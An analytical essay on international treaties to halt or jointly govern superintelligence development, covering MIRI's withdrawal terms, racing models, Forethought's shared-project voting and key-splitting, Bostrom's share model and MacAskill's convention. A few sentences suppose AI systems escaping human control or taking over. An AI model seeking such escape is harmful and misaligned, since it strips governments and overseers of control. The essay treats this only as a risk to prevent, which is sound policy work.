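Unusually, the departing state must spend those 12 months helping inspectors and the Council's members certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must send every cluster larger than 16 H100s abroad, to custody that the Council approves, or make the chips permanently unusable. The same applies to its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a 28-nanometre process, introduced around 2011, or a finer one. Read literally, the duty would cover machinery that makes ordinary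 chips for phones and cars.

After the 12 months, the state is a non-member. Members will normally refuse to sell it AI chips, and they may still take protective action if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these terms go further than anything they readily found in earlier treaties. Their notes mention stronger options that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters to shut them down permanently. Chips could require a licence that several governments must keep renewing. Or the parties could place important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the treaty.

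If the chips were placed abroad, a departing state would not have to co-operate in giving them up. But the United States and China would both have to trust the host country, and it would have to be able to resist pressure from either. A small state might find it hard to destroy American data centres while the American government was demanding them back.

### Whether a state that must disarm first is free to leave

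A state that followed all these steps would lose nearly all its AI chips and the factories to replace them. It would have less AI than if it had stayed, and the other states would be no more willing to let it build superintelligence. It is hard to think of an event that would make withdrawal attractive. Suppose a government learned that a rival was secretly building superintelligence, the most obvious threat to its supreme interests. If it withdrew, it would lose nearly all its chips and the factories to replace them while still facing that threat.

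So the state is free to withdraw. Withdrawal would release it from foreign inspections, from its promise to police its own researchers, and legally from the ban itself, since a treaty cannot impose duties on an outside state without that state's consent. But the state would still lack the means to build superintelligence, so leaving would not free it from the restriction it would most want to escape.

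Scher and colleagues intend this. They want barriers to withdrawal because one departure could set off others, and they point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the NPT. They are particularly worried about a state that joins, builds up a chip industry as a member in good standing and then leaves with it. A duty to give up the equipment seems reasonable given that danger, and a state would know the terms before it signed.

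The article has two weaknesses, and both matter most for the strongest parties. The first is that withdrawal does not depend on certification. The departing state must co-operate for a year, but the article does not keep it bound if its chips are still in place when the year ends. It would be out of the treaty, though still responsible for the breach. Drafters could fix this by making withdrawal take effect only once the inspectors have certified it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons offers a partial precedent because, as Finke notes, it keeps a withdrawing state bound until any armed conflict it is fighting has ended.

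The second weakness is that a departing member keeps its veto. The Council must approve custody of the chips by consensus, and the draft does not suspend the vote of a member that has given notice of withdrawal. If the United States were leaving, it could reject every proposed custodian for its own chips. It would still have a duty to destroy them instead, but the only governing body that could declare a breach of that duty would need the United States' vote to do so.

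### Twelve months or four

Finke recommends a notice period of four months and MIRI a year, and the two periods guard against different dangers. Finke's is meant to free members before an outside state overtakes them. If they had to give a year's notice, they could remain bound for eight months after the outsider opened a data centre that took four months to build. MIRI's gives the remaining parties time to disarm the state that is leaving. MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to gather a country's chips into declared sites, so four months would be very short for shipping them abroad along with the chip factories' equipment.

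Finke's reasoning also depends on how high the treaty sets its limit. He assumes a limit so high that an outsider would need a data centre of about a gigawatt to match it. Under MIRI's ceiling, the outsider would need only a thousand H100s, which can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $30 million, and they would fit in an existing building. No practical notice period could protect the members from an outsider with those chips, so they would have to prevent it from getting them, as MIRI proposes.

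Finke accepts that his calculation would change if members could prevent or predict an outsider's expansion. He says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He bases this on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, and on the disputes that followed withdrawals from the NPT and from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

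The naval treaty shows only that states have given up early exit for a fixed time. According to Finke, any party could end it after about 14 years with two years' notice and no stated reason, and Japan did so. Finke's proposed agreement would also run for a fixed term, initially five years, so its members would give up much less by having no exit clause than the members of MIRI's agreement, which has no end date.

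Even so, MIRI wants to create the situation in which Finke would drop the clause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China halted together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI answers the objection that other countries would race past those that stop by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing does not need every state to join. This reply is fairly strong as long as both leading countries are members, but it does not help if one of them leaves, because that country would take a large part of the coalition's control over chips with it.

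### When holding back is the better choice

Disarmament terms are of little use if governments are eager to cheat. Whether they would be eager depends on what each expects to gain from a race, and two papers have tried to model this.

Many people who favour racing assume that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states instead face a trust dilemma, in which each would race if it expected the other to race, but would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to hold back. These are their illustrative payoffs for one of the two states.

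| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **This state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 2 | 1 |

The crucial number is the 2, which means that racing alone, and probably winning, is much worse than having nobody race. Katzke and Futerman defend this by arguing that the assumption that motivates racing also makes it dangerous. A state has a reason to race only if superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. But if that is true, its rivals have a reason to attack before it finishes. If the state does finish, it will have a system that could overwhelm the strongest armies in the world, including the state's own if it loses control of the system. If it keeps control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

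The payoffs also determine how much trust a treaty needs. Let *q* be the chance that the other state is holding back. Holding back is worth 10*q* on average, while racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *q* is greater than one in nine, about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even inspections that are far from perfect could be good enough.

That conclusion is sensitive to the zero in the table, the payoff for holding back while the other state races. This is only one point worse than the payoff when both race. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care most about survival and see being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, so a much lower figure seems at least as natural. If it were −20, a state would need to be more than 72% sure that its rival was complying to hold back itself.

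One of their own examples supports this. In it, the United States believes it could build superintelligence with a 10% risk of losing control. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad. A government concerned only with survival would build. A treaty would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building to below 10%. Inspections therefore have to make a secret foreign project less likely than a loss of control at home, but they don't have to be perfect. Scher and colleagues also say that leaders may one day weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

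### What an 80% chance of winning does to the bargain

Katzke and Futerman treat the two states as equals. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) offer a model that can handle the harder case of a state that is already ahead. The guarantees are security processors built into AI chips, which could give foreign governments proof of how the chips have been used or block forbidden work. Most of the model would apply to any treaty with good inspections.

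An equal agreement that both sides keep is worth 1 to each of them. *U(W)* is the value of winning the race, *P(doom)* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for everyone, and *P(W|D)* is the chance that a state wins if it is the first to defect. Losing the race and catastrophe both count as 0. A state does better to remain in the agreement if

*U(W)* × (1 − *P(doom)*) × *P(W|D)* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe might be 10%. With those values, a state gains from defecting only if its chance of winning is above 74%. If inspectors detect cheating quickly, the other side can start racing almost at once, so the defector's chance of winning should stay much closer to 50%.

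The same formula can show whether a state would join in the first place, with *P(W|D)* now meaning its chance of winning if there is no agreement. Aarne and Petrie say that joining could make sense even for a state with an 80% chance, given plausible values for the other two quantities. With the values they suggest, joining does not quite make sense at 80%, as the first row shows.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Value of racing with an 80% chance of winning | Better choice |
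|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 1.08 | Race |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.96 | Join |
| 1.2 | 10% | 0.86 | Join |
| 2 | 10% | 1.44 | Race |
| 2 | 40% | 0.96 | Join |

In the first row, the leading state is only slightly better off racing, so its rival could persuade it not to race by making concessions. An agreement worth 1.1 to the leading state would be enough. For instance, the rival might accept a larger American share of permitted chip production. In the fourth row, where winning is worth twice as much as the agreement, the rival would have to offer a deal worth nearly 1.5 times as much as an equal one.

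Aarne and Petrie also state that defecting is never worthwhile once *P(doom)* exceeds 1/*U(W)*, but their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/*U(W)*. If winning is worth 1.5, the threshold is 33% rather than 67%, so agreements are more stable than they claim. If winning is worth 4, the threshold rises to 75%, compared with 25% under their formula, and agreements are much less stable than they claim. The value of a decisive strategic advantage could well be closer to the larger figure.

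Two of the model's simplifications also make agreements look safer than they are. First, it values losing a race to another government at 0, the same as extinction, though losing is presumably better. If losing were worth 0.3, a state would defect once its chance of winning passed about 68%. Second, it ignores that a state with a very long lead could lower its risk of catastrophe by slowing down near the end and taking more care. Aarne and Petrie mention both problems, but think the second matters only for extremely weak agreements. However, any agreement would be weak if one of its parties were close to superintelligence.

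The best argument the models provide for halting early is that an agreement is easier to keep while both states are years from superintelligence and roughly level. At even odds, with winning valued at 1.5, both would stay in even if they thought there was no risk of catastrophe, because each would have a 50% chance of losing. They could therefore disagree about the danger without either withdrawing. As a state gets closer to superintelligence, its chance of winning rises towards certainty, and at the same value only a risk of catastrophe above 33% would then keep it in the agreement.

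The models also suggest that a state determined to race would never use MIRI's withdrawal article, because it would have almost no chance of winning once its chips were abroad. It would do better to breach the treaty by keeping its chips, expelling the inspectors and starting training. The strict exit terms therefore mainly restrain governments that intend to obey the law. They still have some value against other governments, because a state that refused to give up its chips would reveal its intentions up to a year before it was legally free of the treaty.

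### Political will, better algorithms and existing chips

Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, published in May 2026, argues in response that many policies gain political support suddenly, perhaps after a near-disaster or a surge of public concern. It describes a gradual route in which the two countries would first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and notify each other of major training runs. After that, they would start to negotiate limits on training while testing inspection methods together.

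By December 2026 they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which resembles the early part of this route, but they had announced no limit on training. The model above suggests that the shortage of political will matters most in a state that is ahead. A state that is level with its rival may gain from an agreement even if its leaders have little fear of catastrophe. A state with an 80% chance of winning needs to put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% or more, if winning is worth 1.5. The state ahead at present is probably the United States, whose treasury secretary says that American laboratories must keep their lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up that lead.

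Their other main doubt is about improving algorithms. If past trends continue, the computation needed to reach a given capability will fall by two-thirds each year. After one year, a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that previously took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about the amount used for DeepSeek-V3. After five years, it would match a run that previously took 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2025, only about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The technical body could keep lowering the ceiling, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that it could do this, and think it would be wrong to try.

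They propose the research ban to prevent this, and it could plausibly slow the average trend, but sudden advances are harder to guard against. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A secret discovery of that size would give a state a lead that nobody could detect by counting chips.

Scher and colleagues also explain why governments should not delay a halt. Once a model can cause a catastrophe merely by running, or can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough. Inspectors would have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, which is more intrusive and may not be feasible. In August 2025 they thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to raise this problem. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a treaty signed now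 would probably need controls on their use that the draft mostly leaves out.

A last objection is that the draft leaves too many chips in the world. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the ceiling in under three hours. Reaching superintelligence would take far longer, but nobody knows how much longer, and the remaining parties would have only that time to respond. If the parties destroyed existing chips and closed the factories, a state might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also deprive people of AI services that Scher and colleagues regard as safe. They rely instead on good inspections and on governments willing to enforce the agreement.

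Even a halt that worked perfectly would only postpone the commitment problem. The draft is meant to last until superintelligence is no longer catastrophically dangerous to build, and when the restrictions end, the parties will again have to ask what the first state to build it would do with it. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions for lifting the restrictions, including that the world has first set up a single development project under global monitoring.

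## The view that states should share control of one project

Some writers think governments should set up a shared project now instead of waiting for a halt to end. They agree with the sceptics that a winner's promise to share is worth little, so they want to avoid having a single winner. If several governments already run the project when it produces superintelligence, none of them has to hand power to the others afterwards.

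If the leading state promises to admit four other governments to its project's board after it succeeds, it can break that promise by doing nothing. If the four already sit on the board, hold some of the cryptographic keys and have data centres on their own soil, the leading state has to take these away before it has sole use of the system, and the four can see it trying. Sharing control early might also help if a member's government changes. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if one member became more authoritarian, the others could oppose it.

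This argument works only if the other governments have real control when the project succeeds, so the details of votes and keys matter a great deal.

### Nine founders and a ban on outside training

The most detailed plan is "Intelsat for AGI", which Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out with a draft treaty. Its model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built the first global satellite communications network. The nine founders would be the members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is also essential to that supply, but Forethought leaves it out to make it easier for China to join later.

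The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but wants the project to be far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous points.

Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside it, and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. This threshold is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and 100,000 H100s would need about four months to reach it. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved.

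A non-member that kept to the same limit and did not attack members would be "in good standing". It would get a share of the profits, paid access to some of the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty. A country not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

Non-members would still face the problem that sharing control was meant to solve. They would have no keys, and their safety would depend on a promise from a body that might soon be far stronger than they are. If China stayed outside, it would face much the same shift in power as before, except that its rival would be a coalition of nine countries.

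### What 52% of the votes can do

The United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would share 10%. The remaining 23% would go on sale in stages to later members, including large companies. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies' shares would carry no votes. Forethought prefers fixed voting shares to one vote per person, because AI might let a country gain power by rapidly growing its population, for instance by adding digital citizens.

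Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States could make those decisions alone, and nothing could pass without its support, since all the other shares add up to only 48%.

Under the draft treaty, major decisions would need two-thirds of the vote. These include choosing the developer, setting limits on the AI's constitution, deploying a model, releasing its weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), enforcing the agreement and amending the treaty. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other founders have 15, so all nine founders together could just pass a major decision, even if China had bought the whole 23% and every country in good standing voted with China. If a founder with more than a third of a point dissented, the United States would need support from outside the founding group.

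But shares that companies buy, or that nobody has bought yet, carry no votes, so each one increases the American proportion of the votes.

| Shares without votes | Total votes | American proportion | Further votes needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| 10 held by companies | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All 23 held by companies or unsold | 77 | 67.5% | None |

If unsold shares don't count towards the total, the United States would start with two-thirds of the votes, because the last 23% of shares goes on sale only later. It could then amend the treaty alone, or decide whether to enforce the treaty against itself. The draft also lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, which suggests that non-members in good standing might receive profits but no votes. The United States would then have two-thirds of the votes whenever 12 of those 23 percentage points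 carried no votes.

Forethought's summary of the plan includes a rule that would prevent this. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The United States would have to persuade five others, and any four founders could block a decision. The treaty text in the appendix omits this rule, perhaps by oversight, though no other provision would matter more to the eight smaller founders.

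### Keys, switches and data centres abroad

Votes restrain the United States only if it accepts the result. Forethought therefore also proposes physical safeguards in case the United States seizes the data centres after the project creates AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and split them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them.

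Cryptographers can already split a key this way with a method called Shamir's secret sharing. The key is a point on a curve chosen so that any six other points determine the curve. Each founder gets a different one of those points. Six founders can reconstruct the curve and read off the key, but five learn nothing about it, because their points are consistent with every possible key. If American officials seized the stored files, they would need help from five other governments to decrypt the model.

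The weights are hard to protect while the project is using the model, because ordinary chips need them decrypted in memory and whoever controls the building might copy them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing chips in tamper-proof enclosures that encrypt the weights before sending them out, so that only other approved chips could read them. Several technical problems remain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that designers might build such security into the chips themselves in, for example, three to five years. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protecting weights against the most capable adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security, and a government that hosts the data centre would be among those adversaries.

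If a switch works by sending a signal to stop, the host can defeat it by cutting the cable. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an alternative in which each of several countries has a cryptographic key, and a data centre runs only while it keeps receiving signed messages from a minimum number of them. Cutting the cable would then stop the data centre. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to withhold theirs to stop it, so no single government could extract concessions by threatening to stop the project. Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use its switches alone. It suspects that the United States might refuse to accept the switches, and mentions a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

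Even perfect switches would cover only the project's own data centres. If American officials got a usable copy of the weights, they could run the model on commercial chips elsewhere in the country. The switches would therefore be of limited use unless the weights were secure.

The safeguards could still deter a seizure without being perfect. If the United States stayed in, it would receive 52% of the profits. If a successful seizure would give it everything and a failed one would leave it with nothing, and it valued each percentage point equally, it would need a better than 52% chance of success to gain by trying. It would need a higher chance if, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, each further share of the wealth is worth less than the one before. But the gamble is more attractive than this calculation implies, because a successful seizure would also free the United States from the other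 founders' say over major decisions, and a failed one would probably leave it with something.

### What a departing host would keep

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause, so the presumption against withdrawal in Article 56 of the Vienna Convention would apply. American lawyers could argue that it is the founding treaty of an international organisation, a kind of treaty Waldock thought states could leave. The other founders could reply that its ban on training outside the project makes it more like a disarmament treaty. They could add that the parties must replace this interim treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, so nobody needed an early exit. A court could reasonably accept either argument. But if the United States had 67.5% of the votes, it could amend the treaty to add an exit clause with a notice period of its choice.

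During any notice period, the United States would still control every ordinary decision, unless the drafters had suspended a departing member's votes.

The project would own the models, and leaving would not give the United States any legal claim to them. But the United States would still have half of the project's computing power on its territory, and probably most of the engineers who know how to build such systems, since most of the leading AI companies are American. It could not, however, decrypt the stored weights without the cooperation of five other founders.

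The remaining founders would be in a stronger position than the size of their shares suggests. They would have eight of the nine pieces of the key and need only six, so they could decrypt the model without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted file. They would also have the other half of the computing power. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a state with a model's weights also needs the capacity to run it. If everything worked as planned, a departing host would lose access to the model and the remaining countries would keep it. If American officials had secretly copied the weights while the model was running, both sides would have the model, and the United States would also have its commercial data centres.

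In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie suggest a different way for the weaker parties to keep what they had received. A state would load a leading model onto other states' secure chips. The recipients could use the model in private but could not extract its weights or remove its safeguards. The supplying state could not take it back, so the recipients could keep using it after a withdrawal, but they would have no right to later versions.

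### Why the United States might join

Under the plan, the United States would accept limits that it would not face if it built AGI alone. Forethought's first reason for it to join is that others would share the cost. Forethought notes that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The founders would invest in proportion to their equity, while countries in good standing would receive their shares free. Once the project had sold all its shares, the United States would have paid about 58% of the cost for 52% of the profits, saving about $420 billion for every $1 trillion spent.

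The United States would also gain talent and chips. Foreign researchers might be reluctant to help build a system that would make one country dominant, and American researchers might accept strict security more readily in an international project. The other founders could give the project priority for advanced chips, or agree to sell the best ones only to the project.

Other countries could also threaten to retaliate if the United States went ahead alone. They could withhold the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips, close their markets to American AI, stop their citizens from working on it or start a rival programme. Some could threaten cyberattacks or even war. Forethought concedes that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless. It also thinks the threats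 might not need to be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that allies would carry out these threats. They could in principle combine Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But the East Asian allies depend on the United States for defence against China, and it seems doubtful that they could defend themselves or that Britain or France could replace American protection. The paper proposes a looser partnership in which Washington would consult its allies but decide alone, and the allies would be free to leave. The option to leave would give them influence while the United States needed their chips and money. Once the United States had superintelligence, it might need neither, and the threat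 to leave would then have little effect. This gives the allies a strong reason to insist on votes and keys at the start.

### Selling shares instead of sharing control

Bostrom would rather spread ownership of AGI than put several governments in charge of building it. In one version of his "open global investment" model, a single American company develops AGI and sells its shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments and their citizens. A cap, perhaps 20%, would limit how much any one country could buy. The American government would regulate the company and could stop it from deploying a dangerous system. But the government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares.

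The company could separate votes from profits by issuing several classes of share. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share has one vote and a Class C share has 1,000, but both have equal rights to profit. If the company issued one Class C share for every 1,000 Class A shares, the Class C holders would have half the votes and only about 0.1% of the profits. The company could reserve the Class C shares for its founders and for citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. Foreigners could therefore own much of the company without having much say in it.

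Bostrom argues mainly that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments would invent for AGI. Investors could also buy shares immediately, while a treaty might take years. He expects rich and politically influential Americans to own many of the shares and to resist a seizure because they would lose too. This answers the commitment problem differently from "Intelsat for AGI", because the pressure on a dominant United States to keep its promises would come from inside the country. American investors might keep their leverage over Washington long after foreign governments had lost theirs.

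That protection would be weaker if the government confiscated only the foreigners' shares and left domestic investors better off. Bostrom hopes that investors would see any confiscation as a threat to the laws that protect their own property. He also suggests placing data centres abroad and giving other countries the switches described above, but these would face the same technical difficulties as in Forethought's plan.

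Bostrom accepts that the United States might restrict exports of the most advanced systems on security grounds, and that China might therefore continue its own project however many shares it owned. Foreign shareholders would then receive dividends from a technology they could not use. He also acknowledges that other countries might see a joint project between governments as more legitimate, and that it could spare them American tax on their profits. He intends his model mainly for the period before full superintelligence, after which he thinks governance may need fundamental changes. The model could make countries less desperate to win the race, but it would give them little protection if the United States later decided to use superintelligence against them.

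### Bureaucracy, security and concentrated power

Bostrom doubts that an international project could match the speed of a private company, and Forethought partly shares this concern. It lists bureaucracy among the plan's main risks, because a slow project could fall behind its competitors and an incompetent one could lose control of its AI. In response, Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes giving other countries influence over only a few decisions and letting the United States make the rest. This would make the project faster, but over time ordinary decisions about hiring, budgets and research could settle a great deal before a major vote.

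Security conflicts with the safeguards more directly. A single site in the United States, guarded by American agencies, would be easier to protect from foreign spies but also the easiest for the United States to seize. Data centres in several countries would be harder to seize but would give thieves more places to attack. Splitting the key helps against both seizure and theft, but only while the weights are encrypted.

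Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that a single project would probably not be much safer from China. Such a project would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks. It could prompt China to centralise its own AI development, or to blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. The note tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have the skill and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and customers can switch between them. Only rules would limit a single project's power, and a very powerful project might be able to ignore them.

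Under the plan in "Intelsat for AGI", the other founders would have keys and switches to use if the United States ignored the rules, but there is no comparable safeguard if most of the founders act together. Six governments could decrypt the model and, if they had enough votes, direct it against other countries or against opponents at home. Forethought expects this to be less likely than abuse by a single government, since each member would fear the others and few democratic leaders want to rule as dictators. Finke notes that a successful project could become powerful relative to any one member, and that states rarely set out to create such a body. A government that joined would give up some protection against the group in return for protection against the strongest member.

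## The view that states should bind themselves to decide later

The founders of a joint project would have to settle votes, keys and limits on the AI's constitution before anyone had seen a superintelligent system. Some authors propose that states commit to less at first. Their treaty would set when the parties must meet and which questions they must settle, and the parties would decide the answers at the meeting.

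GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* notes that because AI may transform economic and political power, states have a reason to agree on terms beforehand, but that those terms are hard to write when nobody knows what the change will involve. One solution is for states to agree now to be bound by a later decision, within limits they set in advance.

### Reasons to wait

Forethought argues in *AGI and World Government* that designing a government for a world with AGI is very hard, and that people will do it much better after more thought and with AGI's help. It therefore wants the governance of the first AGI project to be explicitly temporary.

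Early mistakes may also be hard to undo. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that states could use AGI to make commitments that bind them indefinitely. It proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse after, say, 20 years unless governments renew them. Thomas Jefferson similarly argued that every constitution expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. Since much could happen in a year of very fast progress, the term could instead end after a set amount of computation.

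Temporary terms can also make it easier for governments to join. According to Forethought, such terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join Intelsat.

### MacAskill's convention

The most developed plan of this kind is MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion* (2026), written for Forethought. He calls it a very high-level sketch. It first defines a threshold that marks the beginning of an intelligence explosion. A panel of leading experts would decide whether the world had crossed it, using technical benchmarks as guidelines, including AI test results, investment in AI and macroeconomic indicators.

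The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month after the panel's declaration, and to hold a convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or commit other aggressive acts. MacAskill is thinking mainly of China and some European countries. Their delegates would provide input, but the United States would probably make the final decisions. He compares this to the founding of the United Nations, when countries gained membership partly as a reward for opposing the Axis powers, but the United States wrote almost all of the charter.

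The delegates would draft a series of treaties. Some would deal with AI itself, including limits on further development, spending on safety, and how many people should have access to superintelligence. Others would divide resources that had suddenly become valuable, such as deuterium in seawater, ocean surface for solar power, and energy and materials in space. The delegates would also consider new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. MacAskill wants one convention to cover all of this because the issues affect each other and would arise at about the same time. The convention could also take up problems nobody has yet thought of.

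He expects a declared threshold to help politicians act, because it turns a gradual process into a single event. AI researchers could add pressure by forming a union whose members would stop work after the threshold unless the United States kept to the plan.

### When the panel should act

If the panel declared the threshold too early, political leaders might not believe that an intelligence explosion was near, and the delegates could get less help from AI. If it waited too long, the world might already face a serious risk of AI takeover, or one country might have become far more powerful than the rest.

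MacAskill wants the convention to meet while other countries can still make threats that matter to the leading state. They could steal its model weights or algorithmic secrets, refuse to supply essential equipment, or even threaten nuclear retaliation. These threats give the United States a reason to bargain. While it still depends on Dutch lithography machines, for example, a treaty that secures their supply is worth a concession. If an American superintelligence had already designed a substitute, the Dutch would have much less to offer.

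The panel's timing would therefore affect the terms each country could get, and delay would usually favour the leading state. MacAskill leaves open who would appoint the panel. If Washington did, it could choose experts who would want overwhelming evidence before declaring anything.

A reader who commented on the note saw two other ways the threshold could fail. The panel might declare an explosion because AI had met a benchmark, even though progress was not exploding. Or governments might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect dangers that had built up gradually. The treaty could reduce the second problem by requiring a convention by a certain year, even if the panel had declared no explosion.

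### Whether a month would be enough

MacAskill's best guess is that the explosion will build up over several months or a few years. If it took only days or weeks, it could be well advanced before the delegates arrived, but he thinks this is very unlikely. If it took much longer, ordinary diplomacy might be enough, and the convention would do little harm. He suggests that the pause could start automatically when the panel declared the threshold crossed. The pause would then not have to wait for the convention to be organised, though the panel could still delay it.

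A short lead is a problem because a rival might keep working during the pause. If the United States were seven months ahead, as Finke assumes, the rival would still be about six months behind after a one-month pause. A two-month lead would make the pause much riskier, and MacAskill accepts that his plan might then fail. He also hopes that the delegates could extend the convention if they needed more time, but three months of talks would use up nearly half of a seven-month lead.

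The pause would also give other countries an extra month to steal the leading models. MacAskill expects those countries to gain more by taking part in the convention than by stealing the models. That is plausible for a government that expects real influence over the treaties, but less so for one that expects only to provide input.

Postponing a decision does not help much if the parties then make it in a hurry, and the delegates would have little time. MacAskill lists ten subjects, counting the unforeseen ones as one, which would leave about three days for each. A 2026 forum post, *carving up the future*, describes how Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493, when they had no maps of the Americas and only the accounts of one voyage. It warns that governments might make decisions about the long-term future in 15 days.

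The post recommends that people start drafting "seed documents" now, so that negotiators can borrow from them. MacAskill similarly points out that the people who draft a new country's constitution often do most of the work well before the constitutional convention. But the more they settle beforehand, the less the convention benefits from what people have learned since.

Even a finished treaty would not normally bind a state until the state ratified it, and by then the pause might be over. Intelsat's founding treaty of 1964, the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966), avoided this delay. A government could sign without reserving the right to approve the text later, or apply the terms provisionally while it waited for approval. The treaty entered into force the day it opened for signature. Governments might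 find it harder to commit so quickly to limits on superintelligence than to a satellite network.

### Whether the agreements would have any force

One objection is that the United States would have no reason to pause if it could gain all the power by continuing. MacAskill replies that a pause would make theft, supply cut-offs and pre-emptive attacks less likely. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about an intelligence explosion that could undermine their own position. These are good reasons to hold the convention, but they don't guarantee that the United States would obey the resulting treaties once it no longer feared other countries.

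MacAskill considers the objection that the treaties would have no force because the United States would soon hold all the power. He first replies that the United States might choose to comply. This is fairly plausible for treaties that would demand little of it, such as one protecting digital beings from mistreatment. It is less plausible for a treaty that limited American AI development or reserved most resources in space for others, because the United States would have to give up part of its dominance.

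His second reply is that the convention could create its own means of enforcement, such as an agreement to develop AI further only through an international collaboration. This is the better reply, because the United States would then not have sole control of the next generation of systems. However, the United States would have to accept the arrangement at a convention where it made the final decisions, and nobody could build a joint project in a month. If American companies resumed work while the project was still hiring staff and installing safeguards, they might finish first. The parties would therefore have to prepare the project before the convention or keep the pause in place until the project was running.

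MacAskill also acknowledges that the League of Nations and the United Nations have had little power over strong states. He notes that narrower agreements have done much better, including the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Those successes support his choice of several specific treaties over a new world body, but none of these agreements had to restrain a party that was about to become stronger than all the others combined.

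### What states lose by waiting

MacAskill thinks the most compelling alternative to the convention is to write substantive rules on these subjects as soon as possible. He still prefers the convention because governments will know more by then and more of them will take the danger seriously. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that for some agreements, knowing more is a disadvantage. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. Similarly, rivals have to agree to share power before they know who will win.

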